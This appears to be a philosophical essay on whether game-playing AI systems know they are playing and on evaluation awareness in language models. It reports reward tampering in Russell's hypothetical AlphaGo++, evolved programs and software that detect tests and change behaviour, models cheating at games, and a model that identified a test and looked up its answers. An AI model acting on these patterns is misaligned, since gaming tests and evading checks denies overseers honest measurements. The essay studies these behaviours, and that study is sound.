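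In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a related distinction between *reckoning*, his term for what computers do so well, and *judgment*, which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's representation of it. A reviewer in the London Review of Books explains that people know their ideas are only representations, which have to give way when the world turns out to be different. The reviewer adds that a computer can be superhuman at chess and have "no concept of what chess is", or even of there being a world.

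If an operator mistyped a move, Deep Blue's record of the game would no longer match the board. Kasparov would have looked at the board, but Deep Blue could only continue from its record, and nothing in it represented the difference between the record and the board.

Some narrow systems are less limited than this. The cleaning robot that gave a 75% probability to an open door allowed for error in its sensor's report, which is a small step towards what Smith wanted. But it could not allow for the possibility that there was no door at all. The reviewer was also unsure how much judgment we need from machines, and thought careful engineering might make a self-driving car safe enough even if it didn't really know what it was doing.

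### Stuck inside the game

The game designer Frank Lantz argued in 2024 that no existing AI can play a game. He compares Deep Blue and AlphaGo to a card that lists the best way to play every hand of blackjack. A person who follows the card is playing blackjack, but the card isn't, because it is a strategy that players use. He thinks the casino does play, because it chooses to offer the game, notices how it is doing, changes its strategy and can stop when it likes.

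Lantz's evidence is the trick with rings of stones that amateurs can use to beat KataGo. KataGo can lose to it a hundred times and play the next game the same way. Its developers noticed the losses, cared about them and decided to do something, which Lantz says is what playing a game looks like. In his view, KataGo can't do this because it can't see the game it is in.

Lantz is right that KataGo doesn't notice its losses, but a simpler explanation is that its search starts from the current position and keeps no record of earlier games. An engineer could add a record and a rule that restarts training whenever the program loses more often than usual. The program would then respond to its losses, still without knowing what a game is. The developers' response to the losses also worked less well than Lantz expected.

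Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He distinguishes two ways a symbol can have meaning. The word "tree" refers to trees, which grammar alone can't tell us, whereas a knight in chess doesn't refer to anything and has meaning only through its role in the game. So a system that masters the roles of the pieces has everything it needs for meaning *within* the game, and Lyre thinks AlphaGo is such a system.

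But Lyre also considers a thought experiment by Ludwig Wittgenstein. A god creates a copy of part of England that exists for two minutes, and in it a man does exactly what an English mathematician does when he calculates. Wittgenstein doubted that the man was calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounded him. Lyre concludes that, by this standard, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it takes no part in the public practice that makes Go a game with rules.

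This is hard to reconcile with Lyre's view that translation programs are indirectly grounded in human practice because they learned from texts that people wrote. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo's first network seems to be grounded in human practice, since it learned from games that people played, while AlphaZero, which learned without human games, would not be. It would be strange if this difference decided which of them could play. In any case, AlphaGo's match games against Lee were part of the public practice of Go. An official would have stopped AlphaGo if it had made an illegal move, and professionals have studied its games since.

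### What would really playing be?

In MIT Technology Review, Daniel Dennett dismissed the claim that machines don't really play chess. He asked what would count as really playing, and pointed out that the world chess federation had sanctioned a 2003 match between Kasparov and a program called Deep Junior. If playing chess means taking part in the practice of chess, the federation had accepted that the program could play.

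We can test the proposed conditions on people. A three-year-old who slides her counter up the snakes in snakes and ladders barely knows the rules, so she doesn't accept them for the sake of the game. By Suits's definition, she isn't playing yet. Lantz, however, calls such a child "the quintessential game player". He also counts dogs that play fetch as players, which makes it hard to believe that players need a concept of a game.

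Suits imagined an obsessive golfer who has let his wife and six children become destitute, and a racing driver who runs over a child on the track because the rules don't allow him to leave it. Suits thought that both men were certainly playing, and more wholeheartedly than the rest of us. So although Dennett connected resigning and accepting draws with a world in which other things matter more than chess, players don't have to believe that anything matters more than their game.

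The child knows that the game comes after lunch, that she can stop, and that the snakes won't bite, and the golfer knows which afternoons he spent on golf. Both can tell the game apart from the rest of their lives and use what they know about it in decisions that are not moves. Deep Blue couldn't do this, though it knew the rules of its game far better than the child knew hers.

Deep Blue therefore seems to have played chess without knowing that it was playing chess. People who deny that it played, and people who conclude from its playing that it knew, both assume that playing chess requires knowing that one is playing. Robert Levinson said only that Deep Blue didn't know, and he was right.

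### Why the wider context can't get in

Nothing mysterious explains this ignorance. Take AlphaGo, and suppose we ask whether anything in it could represent that a particular game is a title match and not a practice game. Information about the match could reach the program's moves only in this order:

context → input → internal activity → move

A basic theorem of information theory limits what the activity can reveal:

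I(context; activity) ≤ I(context; input)

Here, I is the number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. If title matches and practice games produce the same inputs equally often, the right-hand side is zero, so no probe could distinguish the two kinds of game using AlphaGo's activity.

In practice, the right-hand side may be slightly above zero. Lee Sedol's moves differ from AlphaGo's own, so a good statistician could probably tell from the stones alone that AlphaGo was not playing itself. But that information would have been useless to the program. It could only place a stone or resign, and a win counted as +1 in every game, so the best move was the same whatever the occasion.

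The occasion does matter in some games. Suppose a chess player can choose between a quiet move and a risky one:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is worth half | Value if only a win will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| Risky move | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A player choosing between a quiet move and a risky one should normally play the quiet move, but if she must win the last game to win the match, she should take the risk. A program would need the state of the match as an input to do the same. Even then, it would need only a number, as Deep Blue's contempt setting and Watson's formula for the televised match show.

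Training also did not push AlphaGo and its successors to represent the fact that they were playing a game. If one of AlphaZero's units had by chance initially responded to signs that the opponent was human, those signs would not have helped predict the winner during self-play, so correcting prediction errors would not have strengthened the unit's connections. The last term in AlphaZero's training formula, which keeps weights small, would have steadily weakened them. If each step removes a thousandth of a weight, about 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000.

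The fact that Go is a *game* is even further out of reach, because it never varied. Every position in training came from a game, so no unit could have learned to tell games from anything else. (If we count only games as possible situations, the computer scientists' definition implies that AlphaGo knew it was playing one, but we could make a thermostat know that it is in Winnipeg in the same way.)

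In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that, as far as AlphaGo is concerned, the world is just the Go board. Its moves can affect only the board, and its reward comes from outside that world, so it can't try to interfere with the reward. Russell then imagines a more intelligent version, AlphaGo++, which notices that a world made up only of the board would leave a lot unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from. It works out that it is running on a computer and that there must be other beings. It arranges stones in patterns to communicate with them, and eventually persuades them to change its reward so that it always gets +1.

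Russell's story is about what a different kind of system might do, and he doesn't suggest that AlphaGo would become AlphaGo++ by playing more Go. AlphaGo only had to estimate who would win, not explain where moves came from, and a theory about the outside world would not have improved its estimates.

### When the context leaks

Some narrow systems pick up facts from outside their task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In their data, 34.2% of patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from. Ranking the combined scans by hospital alone would distinguish those with pneumonia from those without with an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

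A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right more than 99.9% of the time. Hospitals process their images differently, and technicians place small metal markers in the corners in different ways. A network trained to detect pneumonia scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on scans from a third. Larger and newer networks have the same weakness. In 2025, Edwin de Jong and colleagues tested ten general-purpose networks for microscope images of tissue and found that all of them strongly represented which medical centre had produced the slide.

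A pneumonia network that relies on such clues seems to meet Dretske's conditions for representing where the scan came from. But it uses this information only to raise or lower its estimate of pneumonia. It treats a scan from Mount Sinai as the kind of image that often shows pneumonia, and doesn't represent Mount Sinai as a hospital or as a place with patients in it.

Narrow systems can detect when someone is testing them. In 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had written software for its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced emissions until the test ended. Engineers designed that ability, but selection can also produce it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, recounts how the biologist Charles Ofria tried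 to stop a population of small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed those that copied too quickly. The programs soon evolved to recognise the test from its inputs and stop copying until it ended.

These cases confirm the explanation of why AlphaGo has no such representation. The test changed the inputs to Ofria's programs, the programs could respond to the change, and those that responded survived. So a narrow system can track whether it is in a test. But nobody would say that the programs knew what a test was or knew that Ofria was running one.

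### Situational awareness

Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the term *situational awareness* in a much richer sense. Ajeya Cotra described it in 2022 as a cluster of skills, including a system's ability to tell itself apart from the rest of the world and to understand which outside forces shaped it and who has power over it. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann emphasised a system's ability to work out which of its general knowledge applies to its own circumstances, and to use that knowledge when choosing what to do. In a 2023 report on AI systems that deceive their trainers, Joe Carlsmith asked whether a model knows that it is a model in a training process and understands how that process works.

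Carlsmith distinguished general knowledge about the world from knowledge of one's own place in it. Encyclopedias record that AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, but nothing in AlphaGo connected this fact with the stones on its board. A general language model, trained on a huge amount of text, can make such connections. If you start a game of chess with one, it can state that chess is a game, that you are its opponent and that it is an AI model. If you ask it to move a knight along a diagonal, it will probably reply that this is against the rules.

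A language model that can explain what chess is may still be a terrible player. Knowing that the pieces are chess pieces is separate from knowing where they are. In a tournament for language models that Google's Kaggle platform held in August 2025, Kimi K2 forfeited all four games of its match because it kept failing to produce a legal move, though other models played complete games. Kimi K2 could surely have explained what chess was. Deep Blue could not, but it never lost track of a piece.

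A language model also comes much closer than Deep Blue to Suits's condition, because it can describe the illegal move it refuses to make. It is less clear whether the model accepts the rule for the sake of the game or only because people in its training data usually do. Some general models have acted outside a game's rules to win. In Suits's terms, they would be cheats if they recognised the rules they were breaking, and no chess engine can recognise the rules of its game.

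### Does saying "this is a test" amount to knowing it?

Language models can also recognise tests to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely it was that each came from a test. On the scale used for the X-rays, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Models have since come to recognise tests more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026.

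The researchers in that experiment raised the subject themselves, but models sometimes raise it unprompted. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated tester, and in one it wrote, "I think you're testing me." Such a remark by itself does little to prove that the model knows it is being tested, since it was trained on many stories and articles in which people say similar things.

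Interventions provide better evidence, as they did for chess positions. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Sonnet 4.5's activity that went with recognising a test, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so the patterns had been affecting what it did as well as what it said. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a different model to write code in a particular style whenever it thought it was being tested. They could then alter its activity to make it write as if it were in real use, even when they told it in the prompt that it was being tested.

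A model can also use its guess to find out more. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice suspected that difficult research questions it was working on came from a test, then identified the test and found its answers. Ofria's programs could only stop copying, whereas Claude combined its suspicion with general knowledge about how people test AI models and formed a new plan. This is much more like how a person uses a belief.

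Whether a model's belief that it is being tested amounts to knowledge depends partly on where the model is used. Suppose a model labels 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests. In a laboratory where 90% of its conversations are tests, about 97% of those labels will be correct. If only 1% are tests, as might happen once the public is using the model, about 4% will be correct. Correctly identifying a test in the second setting is a little like reading the right time from a stopped clock, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

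Haugeland's followers would not accept any of this as understanding. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his essay on language to today's language models, and argues that nothing can understand without caring and being able to take responsibility. If so, a language model that explains the rules of chess perfectly understands the game no more than Deep Blue did, because neither has anything to lose. But even if understanding a game requires caring, a system that doesn't care can still have the information that it is playing one and use that information to decide what to do.
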